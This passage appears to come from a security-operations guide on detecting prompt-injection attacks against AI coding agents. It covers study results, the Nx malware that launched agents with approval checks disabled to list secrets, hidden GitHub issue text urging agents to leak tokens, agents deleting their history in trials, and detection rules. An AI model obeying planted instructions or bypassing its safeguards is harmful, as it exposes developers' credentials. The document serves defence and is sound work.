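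How an attack reaches the agent also affects how often it succeeds. When Fu and colleagues placed text in a documentation file, it succeeded in 2.2% to 8.9% of trials, depending on the model. The same text succeeded in 93.3% to 97.8% of trials when it appeared in an error message responding to the agent's own action.

The lowest rates come from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), which replayed 43 attacks found on GitHub against five newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied with eight, while GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models complied with none. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the researchers could judge only the first step of a multi-step attack.

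Attack success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, so no single figure describes how vulnerable agents are now. Comparing techniques within one test is more reliable, because the model, harness and delivery route stay the same.

### What the review of 78 studies can support

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies chosen from 183 search results. It sorts attacks by how the injected text arrives, what form it takes and whether the attack persists or spreads. The abstract counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the introduction counts 31 and 12. The attack techniques are the paper's own categories, so neither count can be compared with the 70 ATT&CK techniques in AIShellJack.

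The catalogue is useful for checking that a SOC hasn't overlooked a delivery route, such as poisoned tool descriptions or MCP servers that change their behaviour after a user has approved them. It can't show which attacks are most common or most likely to work, because it includes no replication experiments and combines studies that used different products and definitions of success.

Some of the review's details are also unreliable. It gives data exfiltration as AIShellJack's most successful category, at 84%, and persistence as the least successful, at 41%. In the original paper, those figures are the highest and lowest rates for whole products and projects, and exfiltration had the lowest rate of any tactic. The review also rates Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low, partly because it says the product requires confirmation for tools and has no automatic approval. Auto mode is now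 the default for interactive sessions, so that reason no longer holds. A team setting priorities should take any numbers it uses from the original studies.

### Incidents

The best-documented case on developers' machines is the Nx compromise of August 2025. Nx is a build tool that had 4.6 million weekly downloads (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes how the attackers first altered the project's build workflow to send them the token for publishing packages. On 26 August they published malicious versions, which stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity.

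The malware stole SSH keys and tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, it started them with options that turned off permission checks and prompted them to list sensitive files. The stolen data ended up in public GitHub repositories.

The agents often did not do what the malware asked. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Inside the Credential Leak* reports that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but the inventory file it requested appeared on only 95 (26%). GitGuardian attributes much of this to refusals, and some tools did explicitly refuse, but there may be other causes, such as nobody having signed in to the agent.

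Several ATT&CK labels fit the case: T1195.001 for the tampered package, T1699 for the attacker's direct prompt, T1083 (File and Directory Discovery) for the inventory, T1552 and T1528 for the stolen keys and tokens, and T1567.001 for the upload to a code repository.

The 2026 evidence on planted text consists mainly of attempts. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents, which is how they found their 43 attacks. Two of them show what attackers wanted:

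- In April 2026, hidden text in an issue on OpenAI's Codex project posed as new instructions for the agent that labels issues. It asked the agent to contact an outside address and print environment variables and the user name. The labels are T1698, T1059.004, T1082 (System Information Discovery) and T1033 (System Owner/User Discovery). The address belonged to a service that security researchers often use, so this may have been a bug hunter.
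- In July 2026, an apparent bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicate issues. They told it to copy the build workflow's GitHub token, in encoded form, into a variable that a later step might publish. The labels are T1698, T1059.004 and T1528.

Neither is a confirmed theft, and both targeted an agent in a build pipeline instead of one on a laptop. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job such as promoting the attacker's repositories, and 8 tried to change the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. In a separate grouping by intended target, 19 attacks were addressed to any agent that reads the item, and these could also reach a developer's laptop. The search did not cover agent instruction files or visible text, so it does not measure how often attackers use the route that AIShellJack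 tested.

### Attackers who use AI themselves

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, covers people who used Claude to attack others, not attacks on a company's own agents. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts with enough detail to map, summarised the activity on each, and matched it to version 18 of ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

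The most common technique was Develop Capabilities (T1587), which 574 accounts (69%) used, nearly all of them to write malware. The next most common were Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) at 64.7%, Data from Local System (T1005) at 55.9% and Impair Defenses (T1562, since replaced) at 54.9%. These frequencies are a poor guide to priorities for coding agents, because an attacker who writes malware with Claude works on their own computer, where the victim's SOC has no sensor.

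In the study, Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score (r = 0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Anthropic thinks the group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Accounts that moved between machines inside a victim's network also scored higher than average, at 56.4 against 46.8.

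The score is Anthropic's own measure, based partly on Claude's grading, so it doesn't prove that breadth is unrelated to actual damage, but it is still a reason not to rank incidents by counting techniques. A hijacked agent that reads one cloud key and uploads it uses only two or three techniques, yet that could matter far more than running a dozen commands that only collect information about the laptop.

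### From permissions to a score

Which of these results apply to a particular company depends on permissions. The SOC should find out which secrets the developer's account can read, whether the agent needs approval to run commands, whether it has administrator rights, and which internet addresses it can reach. The SOC should be cautious about ruling out a technique just because one tool is blocked. When Liu and colleagues told Cursor to put commands in a source file instead of running them in the terminal, 88.2% of 314 tests produced a file with malicious content.

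A simple score can combine the three kinds of evidence:

- **Permissions (P):** 2 if the agent can normally do it, 1 if it needs something extra such as administrator rights, and 0 if it can't.
- **Tests (T):** 2 if the attack succeeded in at least half of the trials on both Codex and Claude Code in the original CARI tests, 1 if the evidence is older or weaker, and 0 if there is none.
- **Incidents (I):** 2 if the technique was part of a confirmed incident involving a coding agent, 1 if there are only real attempts, and 0 if there is neither.

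The priority is P × (T + I), with a maximum of 8. Anthropic's risk score adds all its parts because, as Guru and colleagues explain, multiplying them would erase a serious case in which one part was missing or unclear. The same reasoning supports adding tests (T) and incidents (I), since a new technique may have no incidents yet. Permissions (P) should multiply that sum, because an agent needs no rule for a technique it cannot carry out.

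The ranking below assumes a macOS or Linux laptop with an agent in auto mode, open internet access, keys stored in files and no administrator rights. If techniques tie, the one whose alert would give the analyst the clearest next step ranks first.

| Place | Technique | P | T | I | Score | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1552, Unsecured Credentials | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Worked across products in 2025 and 2026; an alert can name the key to revoke |
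| 2 | T1528, Steal Application Access Token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Stolen in the Nx case and a target on GitHub; the token may be harder to identify |
| 3 | T1567, Exfiltration Over Web Service | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Part of the Nx case; encryption often hides what left |
| 4 | T1195.001, Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Started the Nx case; agents install packages constantly |
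| 5 | T1083, File and Directory Discovery | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | The Nx malware asked agents for it; test evidence is from 2025 and for Discovery as a whole |
| 6 | T1070.004, File Deletion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Agents deleted their history in every product trial, which destroys evidence |
| 7 | T1016, System Network Configuration Discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Very easy to induce, but causes little direct damage |
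| 8 | T1098.004, SSH Authorized Keys | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Worked on products only after rewording; could give lasting access |
| 9 | T1053, Scheduled Task/Job | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Succeeded in 27 of 40 AIShellJack runs on the TypeScript project |
| 10 | T1003, OS Credential Dumping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Usually needs administrator rights; rarely worked on Copilot |

The test evidence for fourth place is the package installation that Fu and colleagues labelled T1546.016. T1195.001 fits the Nx case better, where the attackers tampered with a package that developers already used.

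The first set deliberately omits Unix Shell (T1059.004) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). Unix Shell is part of many of these attacks, but agents start shells all day, so it works better as a condition in other rules than as a separate alert. The SOC can't cover Indirect Prompt Injection until it collects a record of the model's inputs.

The ranking depends heavily on Nx, the only confirmed incident in the scores. If a SOC counted only the attempts on GitHub, the first three techniques would still lead with 6 points each, because those attackers tried to read secrets, steal tokens and send data to outside services. T1195.001 would drop to 4 and T1083 to 2. The top three therefore seem fairly safe choices, but the order below them is much more tentative.

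A company's settings could change the order more than any new study. If the agent runs in a sandbox that blocks all internet access, T1567 scores 0. If developers use short-lived cloud credentials and keep no keys in files, T1552 becomes less urgent and T1528 moves to first place. Giving developers administrator rights would double the score for T1003. The SOC should repeat the scoring whenever the agent's permissions change, and score agents in build pipelines separately, since they often hold different secrets from agents on laptops.

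## Collecting logs from the editor, the terminal and the cloud

A SOC can detect the highest-ranked techniques only if the right logs reach the SIEM, and only for agents it knows about. The first step is therefore to list the agents on the company's computers, including unapproved ones.

### Finding the agents

A software inventory can miss an AI agent, because a working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how to find unapproved agents on Windows laptops. It sorts agents into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI-native editors, editor extensions, local model runtimes, agentic browsers, frameworks, home-made scripts, and supporting infrastructure such as MCP servers. An agent can leave six kinds of evidence: the software's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records,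 configuration files and traces of past use. Claude Code left all six on the test laptop, while a home-made Python agent left only two, a shell and a connection to a model.

An open connection and shell commands are weak evidence by themselves, because many developer tools produce both. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but connect to different services. One of their pairs is a script that polls Anthropic's API and a copy that polls the public index of Python packages. A rule based only on process and connection behaviour must flag both or neither.

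The open-source tool Agent Detector checks which service a program connects to. It has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and it scans each laptop once an hour. For programs outside the catalogue, its main rule matches a process that is connected to a model service and has started a shell or interpreter.

The test bench had 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents, and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times. With a standard user's rights, the tool detected each of the 12 agents in most of its five runs, but two of them in only three. With administrator rights, it detected 11. It raised no false alarms on the harmless workloads, while two simpler rules based on behaviour each flagged four of the nine: the three twins and an ordinary package installation. A company would probably get worse results, because the scans began seconds after each agent started,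 the bench ran on one workstation, and the researchers had corrected the tool after seeing earlier results on the same bench.

In separate robustness tests, the tool missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs in its own virtual machine. It detected an agent that connected intermittently, but in only 15 of 40 scans.

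Providers behind a shared content-delivery network are harder to identify because the same addresses serve unrelated websites. Windows records the address of each connection but not the domain name, so the tool looks for the name in the DNS cache, a short-lived list of recent lookups. Once the entry expires, the tool can't tell which provider the agent is using, even if the connection is still open. In a six-minute test with four such providers, it identified no connections after 295 seconds, and OpenAI's entries lasted 60 seconds at most. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that holds one connection open. Anthropic's API doesn't have this problem because Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for it.

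A SOC can reduce this gap by storing DNS lookups as they happen. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool for Windows, can record each lookup and the process that made it. It can also record process starts and network connections. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but did not test it. It would not help with an unlisted relay.

The inventory should list the version, approval mode, connected MCP servers and date of the last telemetry for each combination of machine, user and agent. An agent that appears in the scan but sends no telemetry needs attention first. MCP servers are easy to overlook because a repository can declare its own, and Agent Detector reads only the configuration files in the user's profile. Claude Code can supply part of the inventory because it exports an event for each plugin it loads, each hook it registers and each MCP server it connects to.

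### What each log can prove

| Environment | Source | What it proves | What it omits | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | EDR process and network events | Which program started which, its command line and the address it contacted | The reason for the command; the contents of encrypted traffic | Somebody with administrator rights |
| Laptop | EDR file events | That a process created, changed or, on some systems, read a file | Often reads, especially on Windows | Somebody with administrator rights |
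| Editor | Editor and extension logs | Which extension was active and when it failed | Usually the full command and the text the model read | Any program running as the developer |
| Agent | OpenTelemetry records | Tool calls, approval decisions and their order within a session | Most content, unless the company turns it on | The developer or a hijacked agent, if the settings are not locked |
| MCP | Server or gateway log | That a call arrived, with which credential and arguments | What the model read before making the call | Whoever runs the server or gateway |
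| Cloud | Cloud audit log | Which key or role called which service, and from where | Anything on the laptop; often reads of stored data | An intruder with rights over the logging settings |
| Source control | Code host's audit log | Which account pushed or changed a repository | Whether a person or an agent wrote the code | An administrator of the code host |
| Build pipeline | Job log | Which workflow ran, on which commit, and what it printed | Commands that print nothing | Anyone who can edit the workflow |

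An MCP gateway is a proxy between agents and tool servers, and it matters most when the server belongs to another company. In source control, the author's name on a commit is weak evidence because git lets the person committing choose it. The account that pushed the commit is better evidence because the code host authenticated it.

An attacker may forge log entries as well as delete them. Canale and Soulis point out that any process running as a user can write a Windows event that appears to come from their detector's acknowledgement window. The same probably applies to any log that an agent writes under the developer's account, so the SOC should check important entries against a source that the account can't alter.

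### What the four products export

All four coding agents can send records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. These records can be metrics (counts and measurements), events (descriptions of single actions) or traces (links between the steps of a task). Events and traces are the most useful for detection. Someone has to turn on the export in each product.

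| Product | Left out by default | Approval decisions | IDs for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts, responses, commands, file paths, tool output | Yes, with the source: settings, a hook or the user | Session, prompt, tool call, user |
| Codex | Prompts | Yes, with the source: settings or the user | Conversation |
| Copilot in VS Code | Prompts, responses, tool arguments and results | Hook decisions, and edits the user accepted or rejected | Conversation, tool call, editor window |
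| Cursor (Enterprise plan) | Prompts, responses, tool arguments and results | None listed for local agents | Conversation, request, sometimes the user |

With Claude Code's default settings, the SOC can see that the agent ran its Bash tool successfully, but not which command it ran. Detection rules for stolen credentials need the `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` setting, which adds full commands, file paths and MCP server names to the logs. Without it, every tool from a user-configured MCP server appears as "mcp_tool".

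OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a tool-result event for Codex with the duration, the outcome and a snippet of the output. Another event shows whether the settings or the user approved a call. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company uses these records to triage endpoint alerts that involve Codex. An AI triage agent reads the original request, tool activity and approvals, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the analysis is right. An attacker could plant text in the logs that reaches the triage agent, so a SOC that copies this design should treat the logs as untrusted input.

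A SOC may receive a detailed Copilot trace that doesn't identify the developer. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* explains that VS Code can add the user and host name only to sessions on the older "Local harness", which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. Copilot has used the newer harness by default since VS Code 1.143, according to LangChain, which makes software for tracing AI applications. Administrators can set custom attributes centrally, which might identify the developer if each laptop can be given its own value. GitHub (2026) added export settings to the Copilot plugin for JetBrains editors in July.

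Cursor sends its export from its own servers, so a hijacked agent on a laptop can't stop it by changing a local setting. By default, Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export* includes only counts of local tool calls, with no conversation ID. To export tool arguments and results, an administrator has to allow conversation content for the team, turn it on for the destination, and then turn on arguments and results separately. Even with these settings on, Cursor builds the records after a turn ends and may drop some. The export also leaves out subagents that a local agent starts.

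Logs can also come from hooks, which are programs that the agent runs at set points, such as before each tool call. Cursor's audit logs never contain prompts or agent output, and Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* directs companies to hooks for logging development activity. In an example hook log from Elastic, a search and security software company, each entry includes the user, host, session, command, file path and MCP server. Having the host and command together makes an entry easy to match with EDR records. The hook runs on the laptop, so the SOC should send each entry off the laptop immediately.

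#### Capturing the planted text

Prompt logging doesn't capture most indirect injections, because the planted text isn't in the developer's request. Claude Code has a beta feature that adds tool output to its traces, but the feature records nothing for a call that raises an error, so it could miss the attacks through error messages described earlier.

In the running example, the agent loads the instruction file at the start of the session, so the planted line may not appear in any tool call. The most complete record is a copy of each request to the model, which Claude Code can export with `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`. By default, it cuts each copy at 60 KB. It can instead write the whole request to a file on the laptop, but a hijacked agent might change that file. Cursor limits tool arguments and results to 8 KiB each, so an attacker could keep an instruction out of the log by placing it beyond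 that point in a long file.

#### Locking the settings

A poisoned repository can also carry settings for the agent. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file. Claude Code ignores repository settings that turn on or redirect telemetry, but a repository can still turn off an export by setting its exporter to "none". Administrators can prevent this by setting the exporter in Claude Code's managed settings, which take priority. Setting the destination there too prevents a developer's settings from sending the records elsewhere.

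The documentation is inconsistent about whether environment variables can override Copilot's managed settings. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) states that a managed value always takes precedence. Microsoft warns that environment variables can still override managed values in the older Copilot Chat extension, and advises removing conflicting variables from managed devices. A SOC should test this on a laptop before relying on the managed settings.

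### Joining the records

EDR and cloud records share no ID, and the agent's own records identify activity by session and tool call, so an analyst has to join the three sources in stages.

The records below are invented and continue the running example. Here, the developer, Mira, uses Claude Code with tool details turned on, and the company has added the laptop's name, LT-208, to the telemetry as a custom attribute.

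| Time | Source | Record | What links it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:10 | Claude Code | Mira submits prompt 7 in session 41 | Her email address |
| 10:04:31 | Claude Code | The agent gets approval for tool call 3, a Bash command; the source is "config" | Session 41 and prompt 7 |
| 10:04:31 | EDR | A shell starts under the agent and opens the AWS credentials file | Host, user, command text and time |
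| 10:04:32 | Claude Code | Tool call 3 succeeds | Tool call ID |
| 10:04:40 | EDR | Another shell under the same agent contacts the attacker's address | Process ancestry |
| 15:20:05 | CloudTrail | Somebody uses Mira's key from an unfamiliar address to take on a role | The company's list of key owners |
| 15:22:47 | CloudTrail | The role's temporary key reads customer files | The temporary key's ID in the role-change entry |

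If the first alert comes from CloudTrail, the analyst works backwards:

1. Look up the owner of the access key, which leads to Mira and her laptop.
2. Search the laptop's EDR records for access to the credentials file, going back to when the company issued the key if possible.
3. Follow the process ancestry (the chain of programs that started one another) from the shell up to the agent.
4. Find the Claude Code event from the same host and user, within a few seconds, whose command appears in the EDR command line.
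5. Use that event's prompt ID to collect everything the agent did for the same request.

The approval source "config" means that Claude Code decided automatically, so nobody approved this command when it ran, although the event doesn't show which setting allowed it. Anthropic recommends sorting a session's events by timestamp and using the sequence number only to break ties, because the number restarts when the developer restarts the program. The planted line isn't in any of these records, so the analyst has to find it in the exported requests, the session transcript on the laptop, or the copy of the instruction file that the incident handler saved.

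Step 4 is the least reliable, because two sessions on one laptop could run the same command at almost the same moment. When Claude Code's tracing is on, each shell command inherits an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, that identifies the tool call behind it. If the EDR sensor records environment variables, the analyst can use this one to match the command to its tool call exactly. By default, Claude Code also sends the same kind of ID with HTTP requests to MCP servers when it connects directly to Anthropic's API, so a gateway that stores the ID could allow an exact match too.

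If the agent had read the file with its built-in Read tool instead of a shell, the only record might be the tool result, which includes the file path when tool details are on.

Commit IDs link agent logs to source-control and build records. When its tool details setting is on, Claude Code records the ID of each commit the agent makes, and Copilot's traces include the current commit and branch. An analyst can search the build logs for the commit ID to see whether the agent's code reached a pipeline. Matching on names and times alone would be less reliable, since several developers may push to the same branch within minutes.

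### Storage and privacy

Metadata takes little storage compared with content. Each tool call that Claude Code runs adds two small events, a decision and a result, plus events for requests to the model. Logs of full requests grow much faster because each request repeats the conversation so far. If every tool call adds *c* kilobytes to the conversation, storing the requests from *n* calls takes roughly *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. For 200 calls that add 2 KB each, this is about 40 MB for one request from a developer. Cutting each copy at 60 KB reduces the total to about 11 MB but loses text from later copies. A company with 1,000 such developer requests a day would store about 11 GB of content daily with the 60 KB limit, or 40 GB without it.

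Logs have to be kept for at least as long as an attacker might wait between stealing a key and using it. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts from the laptop after 30 days by default, so if an attacker waits six weeks, the planted line may be gone. Administrators can set a longer period centrally. Cursor doesn't export anything from before the company turned the export on, so a SOC has to start collecting before an incident.

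Prompts and tool output can contain source code, customer data and passwords, which makes the log store a target for attackers. Cursor removes recognisable secrets before export but warns that its pattern matching can't catch them all. Anthropic advises filtering sensitive values at the collector. Canale and Soulis note that even without content, hourly records of an active agent add up to a timeline of when an employee works with it. In their reading of European data-protection law, the employer's legal basis for monitoring is usually a legitimate interest in security rather than consent, and a company will probably need an impact assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing such monitoring.

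For laptops, a reasonable starting point is to export tool details from every agent, keep them for at least several months, and leave prompts and tool output on the machine until an incident justifies collecting them. But a hijacked agent may destroy the transcript before anyone collects it, as agents did with their history in the trials by Fu and colleagues. A company that considers this risk too high could export full requests to a separate store that few people can read and keep them only briefly. Collecting everything from the start is more suitable for agents in build pipelines, because their prompts come mostly from workflows and reveal less about individual employees.

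## Writing rules for the editor and the terminal

A SOC that collects process, file and network events usually already has rules for detecting human intruders in them. A typical one, Bencherchali's *Potentially Suspicious Child Process Of VsCode*, raises an alert when VS Code on Windows starts a program that an editor has little reason to start, such as the script runner cscript.exe. The rule relies on editors starting few unusual programs, which is less safe to assume once an agent is running. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded a session in which an agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds. The computer logged 64 program starts, although the developer saw only one reply.

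To adapt an old rule, a SOC has to identify the agent's process, follow everything that process starts, and alert only on results that are still suspicious when an agent is at work. Hernández and Lo Prete, researchers at the security company Sysdig, tie each rule to a result instead of an attack method, because a poisoned file and a malicious MCP server can both lead an agent to read a file it shouldn't. Some old rules, such as those for reverse shells, need no change. A reverse shell gives an outsider a command line on the laptop, which is just as alarming when an agent starts it.

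### Suspicious child processes

OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a general-purpose program for running JavaScript, so its process has the name "node", like many others. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) identifies it by its command line instead. The rule raises an alert when a new process meets three conditions:

- Its parent is Node, with a command line that contains "openclaw" or one of the agent's two earlier names.
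- It is a shell, Python, curl or one of several system tools that attackers often use to decode or run files.
- Its arguments don't match any of five commands for listing nearby network devices, which OpenClaw presumably runs in normal use.

Agents run most commands through a shell, so this rule matches much of what OpenClaw does, and Elastic labels its noise as high. The rule suits a company that has banned OpenClaw, but one that allows it would need to add conditions on the command itself. The rule also checks only a process's direct parent, so if OpenClaw starts a program that isn't on the list, and that program starts a shell, neither process matches.

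Another rule from Elastic (2026) doesn't try to list suspicious programs. It reuses alerts that Elastic's EDR has already raised:

1. Find processes whose parent is on a list of AI tools, and note the parent's unique ID.
2. Compare those IDs with the ancestors of each process that triggered an EDR alert.
3. Discard alerts from nine named detections.
4. Raise a new alert if at least two different detections remain under the same AI tool process.

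The query searches a stored list of ancestors, so it can match a program several steps below the agent. In Elastic's first version, from February 2026, a single detection was enough to trigger an alert and the query had only four exclusions. The stricter version should produce fewer alerts, but three of the detections it discards concern credential access or persistence by AI tools, so the SOC has to watch those alerts separately. Each run also searches only the last nine minutes, so two detections ten minutes apart never count together, and the rule may not recognise a background program's ancestor if the agent started the program an hour ago and has been idle since.

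A rule can also check a command before it runs. *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental extension to Falco, an open-source detection engine from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Prempti intercepts each of Claude Code's tool calls, compares it with Falco rules, and allows it, blocks it or asks the developer. CNCF's sample rule, which has critical severity and no ATT&CK tag, blocks Bash calls that pipe text into a shell, a common way to run a downloaded script without saving it. The rule matches plain text, so "| sh" also matches the start of "| shasum", and the rule as printed would block a harmless checksum. It would also miss a script that the agent saves in one call and runs in the next. Prempti can't monitor what a program does once it is running, so CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensor for that on Linux.

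### Changes to configuration and instruction files

Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) covers folders such as `.claude`, `.codex` and `.gemini`, where an attacker could add a malicious MCP server. It raises an alert when a program changes a file there and hasn't made a matching change in the past seven days.

The seven-day condition keeps the agent's routine updates from raising alerts, but it also hides a hijacked agent that edits its own settings with its built-in tool, because the same program will probably have changed a file in the agent's folder that week. The edit is more likely to raise an alert if the agent uses another program. The rule compares only the program's path, not the host, so a program that changed such a file on one laptop counts as familiar on every laptop where it has the same path.

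The exclusions have grown quickly. Elastic's February 2026 version excluded lock files and three kinds of Copilot file. The October version excludes 13 file extensions and 21 folder patterns, among other things. One exclusion cancels part of the rule, because the query includes paths containing "mcp" under VS Code's extensions folder and then excludes the whole folder. Another covers Claude Code's plugins folder, so the rule would miss a malicious change to an installed plugin.

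The rule covers few agent instruction files. A CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the top of a repository is outside the listed folders, and the query includes Cursor's settings and MCP files but not its rule files. A SOC could write a second rule that alerts when anything other than an editor, an agent or git changes an instruction file. This rule would still not detect the delivery in the running example, because git wrote the file during a normal clone.

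Securonix, a SIEM company, has a narrower beta rule for Mini Shai-Hulud, supply-chain malware that changes Claude Code's settings or VS Code's task list on Linux. The rule matches when Node, Bun or a shell writes the file and that program's parent comes from a temporary folder or an npm package installation. A rule like this needs no seven-day history, but it is useful only against malware that installs itself in roughly this way.

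An attacker can also turn off an agent's safeguards when starting it, as the Nx malware did. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* matches command-line options that remove or weaken approval in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot and OpenCode. It has no exclusions, so Elastic suggests adding exceptions for particular hosts or users. It doesn't detect Claude Code's auto mode, which needs no such option.

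### Access to credential stores

Unsecured Credentials (T1552) ranked first in priority. One rule for it, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), raises an alert when an AI tool opens, creates or changes a file from a list that includes AWS credentials, browser password databases and shell startup files. The rule excludes only a settings file named "Local State" in certain Windows folders.

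This rule would miss the theft in the running example because it checks the name of the process that touches the file, and that process was a shell the agent had started. It would also miss a read by the agent's built-in tool on Linux, where Elastic's sensor reports only file creation. The rule would miss reads of SSH private keys too. Elastic's description mentions them, but the query lists only `known_hosts`, a record of servers the user has connected to. Agents often sent out SSH private keys in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

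A SOC therefore needs a rule that includes the agent's descendant processes. Elastic's EDR has "Credential Access via GenAI Tool Descendant", one of the nine rules that the alert-based rule discards. Sysdig's Falco rules work from system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. These include file reads on Linux, and Sysdig can attribute them to an agent by process ancestry.

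Hernández and Lo Prete describe four Falco rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. One detects agents reading sensitive files. Another detects any outside process that reads or writes an agent's configuration folder, so it covers theft of the API tokens and session data stored there as well as tampering. The other two detect when an agent is installed and when it is started with options that disable its safeguards. Sysdig added exceptions to all four after running them on production systems.

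### New persistence and outbound connections

Few programming tasks require a program that starts at every login, so new persistence created by an agent's processes is worth an alert. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports a case where an endpoint rule blocked Cursor from writing a script to the Windows startup folder, though Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the fingerprint of each added SSH login key and the command that added it. A rule for SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004) could use both.

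Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) alerts on macOS when an AI tool, or a package runner such as npx, contacts a domain that is new in the past seven days. It excludes about 100 domain patterns, including GitHub, where the Nx attackers put their stolen data. It also checks only the process that makes the connection, so it misses connections made by curl in a shell the agent started, because curl isn't on the rule's process list.

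A suspicious connection is easier to interpret alongside the events around it. Elastic investigated a July 2026 case in which shells under Claude Code on a developer's Mac logged in to an application through a public tunnel address. The session then started a Cloudflare tunnel that exposed a local service to the internet, and installed LaunchAgents, the files macOS uses to start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel running. Separate rules fired for the unusual domain, the tunnel service and the persistence, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic left open whether this was a developer managing a dashboard remotely or something more serious. It advises keeping alerts for tunnels and persistence at high severity even when the parent process is a trusted agent.

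Elastic publishes one rule for a sequence of events, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*. It detects data being encoded or compressed before a connection, on the grounds that ordinary agent work rarely involves this.

### Severity and tags

| Publisher | Rule | Data source | Severity (score) | ATT&CK tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bencherchali | Unusual children of VS Code | Process starts, Windows | Medium | T1202, T1218 |
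| Elastic | Children of OpenClaw | Process starts | Medium (47) | T1059 and six sub-techniques, T1071.001, T1105, T1140, T1218.011 |
| Elastic | EDR alerts under an AI tool | EDR alerts and process starts | Critical (99) | T1195.002 |
| Elastic | Changes to configuration files | File events, macOS and Windows | Medium (47) | T1546, T1554, T1556, T1574 |
| Elastic | Start options that bypass approval | Process starts | Medium (47) | T1562.001 |
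| Elastic | Sensitive files | File events | High (73) | T1005, T1037.004, T1552.001, T1555 |
| Elastic | Unusual domains | Network events, macOS | Medium (47) | T1071.001 |

Hernández and Lo Prete mapped their rules to ATT&CK and ATLAS, but their article doesn't give the tags for individual rules. It gives a severity only for the installation rule, which is informational.

A SOC should check these tags before importing them. T1562.001 has been out of date since version 19 of ATT&CK. T1195.002 (Compromise Software Supply Chain) is one possible cause of EDR alerts under an agent, but the rule's condition doesn't test for it. The configuration rule has the tag T1556 (Modify Authentication Process), but adding an MCP server need not affect authentication. Its ATLAS tag, AML.T0081, fits much better.

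### A rule for the running example

The rule below is in the style of Sigma, an open format that software can translate into the query languages of different SIEMs. It detects Mira's agent starting a shell to read the AWS credentials file.

```yaml
title: Coding agent's shell names the AWS credentials file
logsource:
  product: macos
  category: process_creation
detection:
  agent:
    ParentImage|endswith: '/claude'
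  shell:
    Image|endswith: ['/sh', '/bash', '/zsh']
  file:
    CommandLine|contains: '.aws/credentials'
  condition: agent and shell and file
falsepositives:
  - The developer asked the agent to fix AWS settings
level: medium
tags: [attack.t1059.004, attack.t1552.001]
```

- `title` is the name that the analyst sees on the alert.
- `logsource` selects the records to search. `product` limits them to macOS and `category` to process starts.
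- `detection` contains the tests. `agent` requires the parent program's path to end in "/claude".
- `shell` requires the new process to be one of three common shells.
- `file` requires the command line to contain the path of the credentials file.
- `condition` raises an alert only if all three tests match the same record.
- `falsepositives` is a note for the analyst and has no effect on matching.
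- `level` is medium because the record can't show whether Mira asked for the file.
- `tags` names the two techniques that the condition matches.

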